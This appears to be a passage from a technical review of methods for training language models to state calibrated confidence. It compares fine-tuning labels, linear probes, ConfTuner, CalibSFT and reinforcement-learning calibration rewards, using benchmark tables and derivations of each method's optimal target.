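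Before training, the models' stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, Llama's Brier score was well below the 0.204 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. Qwen's ECE was low, but its Brier score of 0.229 was worse than the score of about 0.211 it would have gotten by always writing "70%".

As a control, Jang and colleagues repeated Llama's training with random confidence labels. The resulting ECE was about 0.107, which is 0.05 higher than with the real labels but roughly half of what it was before training. Random labels contain no information about which questions are hard, so about two thirds of the ECE improvement with real labels probably came from the model learning to write lower numbers in general. Jang and colleagues don't report AUROC for this control.

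#### Asking before and after the answer

Accuracy rose slightly when the request for confidence came after the answer, but fell below that of the untrained model when the request came before the reasoning. The drop was sharp without the KL penalty. Even with the early request, the template has the model write its confidence last, after the trace and the answer, so the drop didn't come from committing to a number too soon.

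Jang and colleagues suggest that, without a constraint on the trace, the model improves its calibration at the expense of its reasoning. But the training traces were sampled before the loss was computed, so reasoning worse on new questions can't reduce that loss. The decline is more likely a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses to reason. When the request for confidence comes after the reasoning, the model reasons from the same prompt as before, and the request marks where the new behavior begins. When the request comes first, the model reasons in a context that training has tied to stating confidence, and the loss doesn't penalize any damage to the trace. The KL penalty does, which fits the finding that it helped.

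The late request affected the reasoning too, since Llama's responses grew by 27%. Jang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for self-checking in the responses, such as recalculating a result or announcing a double-check. They found it in under 1.5% of responses before training and 20% after, mostly in responses that ended in low confidence. Responses with a stated confidence of 0 were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's average response.

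They describe this as the model compensating for low confidence by reasoning longer. However, the model writes the number after the trace, so a long, hesitant trace could instead lead to a low number. A hard question could also cause both. Some low-confidence responses got stuck in repetitive loops, which raises the average length without any useful checking. The random-label control does suggest that real labels contributed to the increase, because its responses were about 49 tokens shorter, which removes most of the increase. The accuracy gain was 2.7 points, or about 35 of 1,319 questions, and most of it also disappeared with random labels.

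#### Trying again when confidence is low

Jang and colleagues also gave the model a second attempt whenever it stated a confidence of 30 or less, with a prompt telling it to try a different approach:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 56 points |
| 10 | 143 | 55 points |
| 20 | 38 | 32 points |
| 30 | 29 | 21 points |

That is about 106 more right answers among 226 questions, a surprisingly large gain given that the stated confidence was trained on marginal accuracy. If the model had a 10% chance on a question, a plain second attempt would also succeed about 10% of the time, but these succeeded at least 55% of the time. Either the new prompt made the model a far better solver, or the stated 10% reflected a trace that had gone wrong on a question the model could often solve. Asking the question again without the new prompt would distinguish the two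 explanations, but Jang and colleagues don't report such a control.

All ten traces of a question have the same label, which pushes the model towards a confidence that depends only on the question. Consistent with this, Jang and colleagues found similar calibration curves whether the trained model stated its confidence before or after reasoning, but the two confidences could still differ in how well they rank answers.

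### Training without examples of low confidence

Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B shows that a seemingly sensible choice of training data can ruin the method. He pre-registered his procedure and decision rules before collecting the evaluation data. He converted the number of correct answers out of ten into a confidence target from 5% (none correct) to 95% (all correct), and trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that target.

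Cacioli's plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 of the 2,000 questions. For 963 of them, all ten answers were right, so at least 87% of the targets were 95%. A model can do well on such a set by always writing "95%". On 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the decision rules required Cacioli to stop.

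He then ran an exploratory version that he had not planned, with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model wrote 5% for 494 questions and 95% for 498 of them, and almost never anything in between:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

The model's stated confidences are too extreme by about 17 points at both ends, giving an ECE of about 0.17. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would fix most of that error but leave only two levels of confidence. Intermediate values are missing partly because of the training targets, since about 85% of the questions had either no right answers or ten. Cacioli also had the model write its most likely token each time, which probably contributes.

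A linear probe on the model before fine-tuning did slightly better than the confidence that the fine-tuned model wrote. Cacioli fitted the probe to the hidden state at the end of the answer, using the same 2,000 questions, and it had an AUROC of 0.805. The entropy of the first answer token, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.701. So the fine-tuned model's main advantage over the probe is that people can read its confidence directly.

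Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong training answers are unlikely to be the main cause, although nearly half of the training answers were wrong and Cacioli's loss covered the answer as well as the confidence. In the planned version, which he had filtered so that every training answer was right, accuracy still fell to 49.6%. The filter therefore did not prevent the drop, as he had designed it to. Training on confidence tokens alone might avoid the problem, since it doesn't directly train the answers.

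#### The 0.999 ceiling

Cacioli compares 0.774 with the 0.999 he obtained by counting right answers in ten samples, and concludes that the model kept about 77.5% of the signal. Counting right answers requires the answer key, so sampling could not reach 0.999 on new questions. The right comparison would be with the score obtained from agreement among the ten samples, which he doesn't report.

The percentage is also misleading because it is calculated relative to 0 instead of chance (0.5). Relative to chance, the model kept (0.774 − 0.5)/(0.999 − 0.5), or about 55%.

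#### The MMLU result

The model trained on real targets also seemed to improve greatly on 498 MMLU questions, none of which were in its training:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Replies the parser could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2% | 0.535 | 498 |
| Trained on real targets | 77.4% | 0.616 | 470 |
| Trained on shuffled targets | 56.1% | 0.523 | 66 |

A gain of 23 points from fine-tuning on trivia is hard to believe, especially since accuracy on trivia went down. The three models wrote their answers in different formats, and Cacioli used a different parser for each format. The percentages also appear to count only the replies the parser could read. If the unreadable ones count as wrong, the model trained on real targets falls to 73.1% and the one trained on shuffled targets falls to about 7%. The first figure is still a large gain.

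The shuffled control can't support Cacioli's claim that the improvement depends on the real targets, because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable and those may not resemble the rest. The answer format could have changed how well the model chose an option, or how well the parser recognized its choice. Cacioli lists the format as one of three possible explanations and calls the accuracy gain suggestive. Testing all three models with the same answer format would help show whether the format explains the gain.

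### Confidence habits in reasoning models

Reasoning models tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and they were concentrated at a few high values even for wrong answers. The researchers call this initial distribution the confidence prior.

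They argue that the habit is hard to remove with reinforcement learning, which has the model write responses and raises the probability of those that earn a higher reward. A model can only learn from numbers it actually writes. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes the number c_i, u_i the expected reward for that number, and J the average reward over all the numbers it might write. Then the training signal for c_i is

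π_i · (u_i − J)

Suppose the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, and the model has a 30% chance of being right. It writes 0.95 in 98% of samples and 0.30, the best value, in the other 2%. The expected rewards are −0.63 for 0.95 and −0.21 for 0.30, and the expected policy gradient on the logit for 0.30 is only about 0.008. If the model wrote each number half of the time, the gradient would be about 0.106, or 13 times as large.

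This account fits their experiment with Qwen3-8B, where reinforcement learning with such a reward lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC during training. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

#### Mixing two labels

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each response the target

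c* = 0.5 · q + 0.5 · z

where q is the share of the 50 responses that are right and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it isn't. In the running example, with 42 right and q = 0.6, a trace ending at 42 gets 0.8 and one ending at 36 gets 0.3. The targets average 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.6, which is the marginal accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that this always holds, so for a predictor that sees only the question, the best output is still the marginal accuracy.

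A model that has just written a trace has more information, and its best output is halfway between its estimate of the marginal accuracy and the chance that this particular answer is right. If a trace makes it almost certain that 42 is right, the target is still 0.8. The number is then not an accurate estimate of either quantity. This matters less for CalibSFT than it would for a finished estimator, since CalibSFT only prepares the model for further training.

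CalibSFT makes two other choices to address the problems in the experiments by Cacioli and by Hager and colleagues. One is to draw the same number of responses for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. This gives the model plenty of examples with targets between 0 and 1, but it can also distort the probabilities the model learns. If 90% of the responses to a type of question have a target of 1 and 10% have a target of 0, equal draws make the two equally common, and the model may learn 0.5 instead of 0.9. Wang and colleagues tested this and report that calibration stayed comparable.

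CalibSFT also trains the model on the confidence tokens of all responses, but on the reasoning and answer tokens of only the correct ones. This gives the model examples of low confidence without training it to copy the mistakes that go with them.

#### Results with and without reinforcement learning

These are averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics benchmarks, where reinforcement learning used a reward for correct answers minus the squared confidence error:

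| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 |

CalibSFT alone reached the same ECE as reinforcement learning alone, but it ranked answers less well and didn't improve accuracy. Adding it before reinforcement learning helped with all five reward methods Wang and colleagues tried, cutting ECE by 0.014 to 0.137 and raising AUROC by 0.040 to 0.113. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

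Wang and colleagues also compared formats for stating confidence. After CalibSFT and reinforcement learning, a model that could write only "low", "medium" or "high" had an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.796 on the mathematics benchmarks. With whole numbers from 0 to 9, the ECE was 0.141 and the AUROC 0.841. With probabilities to two decimal places, they were 0.086 and 0.863. Probabilities in steps of 0.05 gave nearly the same AUROC as those in steps of 0.01, but a higher ECE of 0.121.

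## Using a probe's estimate as the fine-tuning label

In Cacioli's experiment, a linear probe ranked answers slightly better than the fine-tuned model's written confidence did. Xi and colleagues use a probe to score a model's own answers, replace the model's written confidences with those scores, and fine-tune a copy of the model on the edited text. The fine-tuned model then works without the probe. They call this probe-guided self-distillation because the model learns from its own output.

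### The probe

Xi and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, on factual questions. Each model reasons, writes a fixed marker, and then gives its answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and its input is the hidden state at the last token before the answer. It was trained on right and wrong responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen, the probe did best at layer 24 of 40 on TriviaQA validation questions.

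The probe was far better calibrated than the confidence the model stated, including on three benchmarks that had no part in its training. These are EntityQuestions (simple questions about named people, places and things), NQ-open (questions people typed into Google) and SimpleQA Verified (short, hard factual questions):

| Qwen3-14B on | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
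| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap for a model that forecasts events. A probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model wrote.

### From probe scores to a fine-tuned model

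The procedure has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, at a temperature of 1.5 so that they vary.
2. **Score.** The probe gives each response a probability p of being right.
3. **Overwrite.** The probability, as a whole percentage, replaces the final confidence and any confidence number inside the trace. Everything else stays the same. In one response, Qwen named York as the first UK city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave this response 0.665, so both mentions of 85 became 66.
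4. **Filter.** An edited response can contradict itself, for example if "definitely true" now stands next to a confidence of 35. A second language model rates how well the wording fits the number on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 passes. Xi and colleagues keep one response per question, starting the search with those closest to the question's average score.
5. **Fine-tune.** Training starts from the base checkpoint, the version of the model that existed before its training as an assistant. The loss covers the whole response, and for Qwen the tokens of the final confidence count three times as much as the others.

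The filter in step 4, like Cacioli's, can remove low-confidence examples. Ministral's uncertain traces often contain several conflicting numbers, and only about 19% of its responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. Xi and colleagues compensated by choosing the final 10,000 training responses to match the original mix of difficulty and accuracy. This matching lowered Ministral's average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105 but made no real difference on Qwen, where the filter had hardly changed the mix.

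Starting from the base checkpoint also raised accuracy. Out of domain, Qwen answered 27.9% of questions correctly, compared with 25.8% when training started from the reasoning model. On TriviaQA, nearly all of the gain came from traces that mentioned the correct answer more often.

A variant of the method gives every response to a question the same label, the average score over its 20 responses:

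p̄ = (1/20) · Σ_j p_j

If the probe is calibrated for single responses, p̄ estimates the original model's marginal accuracy at a temperature of 1.5. Xi and colleagues, however, tested the fine-tuned model at 0.6.

### Comparing the labels

To compare labels, Xi and colleagues ran the same pipeline with two other sources. One was sampled accuracy, the share of the question's responses that were right, and the other was the agreement rate. The table shows Qwen3-14B's stated confidence, with out-of-domain figures averaged over the three other benchmarks:

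| Training | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out of domain | AUROC, out of domain | Brier score, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| None, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Sampled accuracy as label | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Agreement rate as label | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
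| Probe score as label | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Question's average probe score as label | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Isotonic recalibration was nearly perfect on TriviaQA but did badly elsewhere, because a stated confidence of 90 corresponds to much lower accuracy on harder questions. Training on the sampled responses without changing their stated confidence also failed, leaving the out-of-domain ECE at 0.522.

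Predicting each benchmark's overall accuracy for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.175 out of domain. ConfTuner and the two probe versions do better than this baseline, while the models trained on sampled accuracy and agreement do worse. On SimpleQA Verified alone, none of these models beats the baseline, which scores about 0.07 compared with 0.10 for the probe versions.

Xi and colleagues' fine-tuned model, which they call the student, doesn't quite match the probe, whose out-of-domain ECE was 0.062. The labels ranked similarly for Ministral, with an out-of-domain ECE of 0.251 for sampled accuracy, 0.169 for agreement, 0.140 for probe scores and 0.089 for question averages.

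Some of the trouble with agreement probably comes from how answers are matched. On 13.4% of the TriviaQA questions, the probe's average was far above the agreement rate. Qwen's accuracy on these questions was 0.766, but the agreement rate was about 0.385. If all correct answers to a question counted as matching, average agreement would be at least 0.766², or about 0.59. The grouping therefore seems to have separated correct answers that were worded differently.

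### ConfTuner

*ConfTuner* doesn't need a probe, or any estimate of confidence to serve as a label. It needs only a single outcome, y, per question. Let q_i be the probability that the model writes the whole number i, from 0 to 100, as its confidence. The loss is

L = Σ_i q_i · (y − i/100)²

For a response with a chance η of being right, the expected loss is

Σ_i q_i · (η − i/100)² + η(1 − η)

The loss is lowest when the model puts all of its probability on the number closest to η. At η = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 for writing 60 and about 0.36 for writing 95. This avoids the earlier problem, where the model learns to write 95 or 5 and never the average.

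In the original experiments, training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, cut the average ECE over five benchmarks from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287.

Those models answered without long reasoning. Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with the same loss, and out of domain it ranked answers better than the model trained with their own method. Most of its lead came from SimpleQA Verified, where its AUROC was 0.769 against 0.673 for question averages, but it ranked answers worse on NQ-open. These figures come from a single training run.

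ConfTuner's weakness is that it trains only the final number. About 22% of the responses also contained a confidence inside the trace, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In a typical case, the trace ended with a confidence of around 60% and the model then gave 20% as its final number. With probe scores as labels, such a gap appeared in only 0.1% of the responses that had both numbers, because the two numbers always matched in the training examples. ConfTuner's mismatch may not matter to a reader who sees only the final number, since that number is a reasonable estimate, but it is a defect for someone who reads the trace to decide how far to trust the answer.

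### Why the more accurate label trains a worse model

The poor result for sampled accuracy is surprising because it is the better estimate of marginal accuracy. Xi and colleagues split each training question's 20 responses into halves, computed labels from one half, and compared them with the accuracy of the other. After removing the second half's own sampling noise, the root mean squared errors for Qwen were:

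| Label | From 1 response | From 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Average probe score | 0.229 | 0.187 |

Averaging over more responses greatly improves the estimate from sampled accuracy but barely improves the probe's, so most of the probe's error is not sampling noise. The probe also pulls its estimates towards the middle. Its average estimate was at least 0.95 on 41.6% of the questions, while sampled accuracy was that high on 57.5%.

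#### Swapping ranks and values

The two labels differ in how they rank the training responses and in the values they assign. To separate these differences, Xi and colleagues built hybrid labels that take the ranking from one source and the values from the other. Suppose three responses have sampled accuracies of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and probe scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Ranking by sampled accuracy and using the probe's values gives labels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Ranking by probe score and using the sampled accuracy values gives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.

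They trained a student on each kind of label, and retrained the sampled-accuracy student for the comparison:

| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out of domain | Correlation with own training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy | Sampled accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Sampled accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Sampled accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
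| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

The probe's less extreme values halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA but had no effect out of domain. The probe's ranking alone accounted for about 70% of the out-of-domain improvement.

Measured by the Brier score, 92% of that improvement came from questions that Qwen almost never answered correctly, which made up 56% of the out-of-domain test. On these questions, the average stated confidence was 0.29 for the student trained on sampled accuracy and 0.18 for the one trained with the probe's ranking. Sampling noise can't explain this difference, because the share of right answers has almost no noise when the model is almost always wrong.

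#### What the student can learn

Xi and colleagues' explanation is that a student can learn only what its hidden state encodes. Suppose two training questions produce nearly the same hidden state, but the model happens to remember only one of the answers, so its marginal accuracies are 90% and 10%. Sampling produces those two labels, while the probe labels both questions about 50%, which is off by 40 points on each. But 50% is the best available estimate for a new question with a similar hidden state. A student trained on the sampled labels has to memorize which question is which, and that doesn't help on new questions.

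Under the earlier approximation for a predictor's excess error, taking more samples per question removes only the sampling noise from the labels. Using a probe's score as the label also removes differences that the inputs can't explain, because the score depends only on the hidden state. The correlations in the table fit this explanation, since students reproduced probe-ranked labels more closely. On 104 training questions that Qwen almost never got right, the student trained on sampled accuracy hadn't memorized its labels and missed them by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for the students trained on probe-ranked labels.

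Random variation in the confidences that models write may also be part of the explanation. In Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, described below, the student trained on sampled accuracy gave confidences with a standard deviation of 0.198 when it answered the same prompt repeatedly, against 0.088 for the student trained on probe scores. If this variation is unrelated to which answers are right, it adds its variance to the Brier score, which is 0.039 for the first student and 0.008 for the second. The difference of 0.031 would account for most of the gap between their Brier scores of 0.137 and 0.102. We would expect this variation from a model that has learned a range of labels for similar questions and draws one at random.

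ConfTuner's result supports the same conclusion. Single outcomes are noisier than sampled accuracy and contain just as much variation that can't be predicted from the hidden state, yet ConfTuner's out-of-domain ECE was 0.125, against 0.227. Its loss rewards predicting the average outcome, which may explain the lower ECE, but ConfTuner also changed far fewer weights and started from a different checkpoint.

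One test, which needs little compute, is to average the numbers that the student trained on sampled accuracy might write, weighted by their probabilities. If this removed most of the gap to the probe-trained student, the written format would be the main cause. A test of the learnability account would split sampled accuracy into the part a predictor can get from the hidden state and the remainder. One student would train on the full labels and another on labels with the remainder shuffled among questions. If the student can't learn the remainder, the two should do equally badly on new questions, and a student trained on the predictable part alone should beat both.

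Xi and colleagues ran neither test. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove the explanation and covers only Qwen. The explanation also assumes that the base checkpoint the student starts from represents questions much as the reasoning model does.

### Why the probe is bad at choosing answers

A good confidence score might seem useful for picking the best of several answers. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from Qwen and chose the one with the highest probe score:

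| Benchmark | Highest probe score | Majority vote | At least one of 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Overall, the probe did no better than a vote, although many questions had a right answer among the 32 responses. Its AUROC was 0.948 over all responses on TriviaQA, but only 0.650 among responses to the same question, pooled over the four benchmarks. Counting how often each answer appeared did about as well on that second measure, with an AUROC of 0.637.

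A good estimate of marginal accuracy should look like this, since a perfect one has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. The probe's 0.650 means it has learned a little about individual responses, which is possible because it was trained on single outcomes. Using question averages as labels discards that information, yet it left AUROC unchanged out of domain and lowered ECE.

A better-calibrated confidence score can be worse at selecting the right answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted the votes of sampled answers by confidence, using nine models. The model's own 0-or-1 rating of its answer had the lowest ECE after rescaling, 0.005, but ranked the right answer first in only 52.2% of within-question pairs. The probability of writing "1" had a higher ECE, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of the pairs correctly. With ten samples,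 weighting by the rating needed 10% fewer samples than a plain vote would need for the same accuracy, and weighting by the probability needed 46% fewer.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty in five reasoning models as how sharply they concentrate their token probabilities. Averaged over whole responses, certainty always separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Evidence of difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker evidence of correctness was concentrated near the end. The paper's method used certainty in the early part to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty in the last part to weight their votes. It reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens used by a majority vote over 256 responses, which reached 78.7%.

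When confidence mostly reflects the question, the confidences for mutually exclusive answers can also add up to more than 1. In the running example, giving both 42 and 36 a marginal accuracy of 0.6 makes a total of 1.2, although both can't be right. Xi and colleagues added up the confidences the model gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same TriviaQA question. The average total fell from 2.29 for the original model to 1.38 after training on probe scores, still above 1.

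### Multiple-choice questions with shuffled options

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and researchers can reorder the options without changing the question. Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen on MMLU, using 10,235 training and 1,502 test questions from 40 knowledge subjects. They shuffled the options at random for each training response and presented each test question in four orders, with the right option once in each position. The out-of-domain test used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options.

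The last column of the table is the standard deviation of a question's stated confidence across orders on MMLU, after removing the variation that repeated sampling would cause:

| Source of confidence | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | Variation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.085 | 0.729 | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| Sampled accuracy as label | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.072 |
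| Probe score as label | 0.023 | 0.854 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| Question's average probe score as label | 0.023 | 0.856 | 0.057 | 0.035 |

All three students answered about 84% of the MMLU questions correctly, so the label changed only their stated confidence. The original model's confidence hardly varied with the order because it was near 0.9 for almost every answer. Sampled accuracy was again the more accurate label on the training questions, with an error of 0.066 against 0.255 for the probe, but the student trained on it was again worse.

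Shuffling also exposes the errors that none of these labels fixes. Xi and colleagues grouped the test questions by whether the model's majority answer stayed the same in all four orders. The table gives the average confidence in each group, with accuracy in parentheses:

| Source of confidence | Same answer, right | Answer changes with the order | Same answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.94 (0.99) | 0.85 (0.42) | 0.89 (0.04) |
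| Probe on the original model | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.57 (0.42) | 0.67 (0.04) |
| Sampled accuracy as label | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.51 (0.44) | 0.65 (0.07) |
| Probe score as label | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.69 (0.06) |

When the model gives the same wrong answer in every order, the probe's confidence averages 0.67, although the model is right only 4% of the time. When the answer changes with the order, the probe's confidence is lower, at 0.57, although the model is right ten times as often. The overall ECE can still be low because questions with the same wrong answer in every order are a small share of the test and are grouped with others of similar confidence that the model usually gets right. Having training questions with known answers didn't help either, since the probe's confidence averaged 0.71 on those the model never answered correctly.

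*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that four common families of error detector all do much worse on errors that a model repeats consistently. Adding a second model as a verifier improved detection, even when the verifier had only 3 billion parameters.

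## Reinforcement learning with scoring rewards

Most of the methods above sample answers from the model specifically to make labels, but reinforcement learning already produces the same kind of samples during training. The usual method for training reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of responses to each question, a program checks each answer, and training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If six of eight responses are right, the group's success rate of 0.75 estimates the model's marginal accuracy on that question without further sampling.

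Plain RLVR does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that RLVR inherently produces overconfidence. In *CALIBER*'s tests, the AUROC of a 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502 (chance level) after RLVR. The methods in this section add a reward for accurate stated confidence.

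### The squared-error reward

Let c be the confidence that the model writes and t the target. The reward is

R = −(c − t)²

The target can be the response's own outcome z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, or the success rate of all N responses in the group, p̂ = (z_1 + … + z_N)/N.

Suppose the model writes c before it starts to reason, and that writing c doesn't change how it then reasons. Both targets then equal the marginal accuracy, m, on average, and the earlier formula for noisy labels applies, with one sample or with N:

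E[(c − z)²] = (c − m)² + m(1 − m)

E[(c − p̂)²] = (c − m)² + m(1 − m)/N

The second term doesn't depend on c in either line, so both rewards are highest at c = m. They differ only in the noise term, which at m = 0.6 is 0.24 for a single outcome and 0.03 for a group of eight.

In supervised training, this noise averages out over many questions. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by comparing the rewards of responses to the same question. Suppose m is 0.6, and one response states 0.9 while another states 0.6. With single outcomes as targets, the response that states 0.9 gets −0.01 if its answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, while the other gets −0.16 or −0.36. The response with the worse estimate therefore earns the higher reward whenever its answer is right, which is 60% of the time. With the success rate of eight responses as the target, the response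 that states 0.9 earns the higher reward in 11% of comparisons, the one that states 0.6 does in 68%, and the rest are ties.

The average reward is still higher for 0.6, at −0.24 against −0.33, because 0.9 loses by a lot when it loses. Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which gives each response an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. The 0.9 would then win 60% of the time and lose 40% of the time by the same margin, and training would push the model towards overconfidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) leaves out the division for this reason, as does *CALIBER*.

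### The same target after the reasoning

The equivalence breaks down when the model writes its confidence after the answer, because the trace is evidence about that particular answer. Let q be the chance that the answer is right given the question and the trace. With the single outcome as the target, the best number is q. With the group's success rate, the response's own outcome has an expected value of q, but the other N − 1 responses come from separate traces and have an expected value of m. The best number is therefore

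E[p̂ | trace] = q/N + (N − 1)m/N

Suppose the model usually fails a question, with m = 0.4, but this trace contains a convincing check, so q = 0.9. In a group of eight, the best number under the group target is 0.9/8 + 7 × 0.4/8 = 0.46, so the reward trains the model to ignore nearly all of the evidence in the trace. Larger groups make this worse. In a group of 32, the best number falls to 0.42.

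A mixture of the two targets falls in between. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, prove that for t = γz + (1 − γ)p̂, the best number is

wq + (1 − w)m, where w = γ + (1 − γ)/N

In the example, with N = 8:

| Target | Best number | Added squared error from missing q | Noise for a given question, relative to a single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single outcome (γ = 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
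| Half and half (γ = 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Group success rate (γ = 0) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.125 |

In every row, the best number is the average of m over a question's traces, as with CalibSFT's mixed labels, even when that average differs from the chance that an individual answer is right.

### Where each method puts the number

The main methods differ in where the model writes its confidence and which target they use:

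| Method | Position of the number | Target |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after the answer | single outcome |
| COREA | after the answer | group success rate |
| DCPO | after the answer | half single outcome, half group success rate |
| CoCA | before the answer | group success rate |
| CALIBER | before the reasoning and after the answer | group success rate before, single outcome after |

RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model answers, reasons about its uncertainty, and states a number, and its reward is

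z − (c − z)²

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's formula with z = 1 and z = 0. On factual reasoning questions, training with this reward lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating the average accuracy would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model had learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

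Wang, Ma and Liu keep RLCR's reward but have the model list its possible answers with a probability for each, plus a "None of the above" option when there are too many answers to list. If the probabilities don't add up to 1, the reward is −1. In the running example, the model would have to write 0.6 for 42 and 0.4 for 36, rather than 0.6 for both. With Qwen3-4B, the Brier score on multiple-choice questions was 0.228, compared with 0.340 for RLCR with a single confidence number, at about the same accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026), another variant, uses confidence stated in the reasoning as well as confidence in the final answer.

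COREA, from *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), trains a small model to state its confidence and passes a question to a large model when that confidence is low. This lowered costs by 7% to 22% while keeping accuracy within 2 percentage points of the large model's. Routing mostly depends on whether the small model can handle the question, so the group target does less harm here than it would to someone judging a single answer.

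DCPO, from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trains the reasoning and answer tokens with an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens with an advantage based only on calibration. Its calibration reward is −|c − t| instead of a squared error, so it has the problem with absolute error described earlier. With m = 0.4 and a large group, the mixed target t is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The median of the target maximizes the expected reward, so the best c is 0.7 whenever q is above one half and 0.2 whenever q is below. The model should therefore learn to give the same confidence to an answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance.

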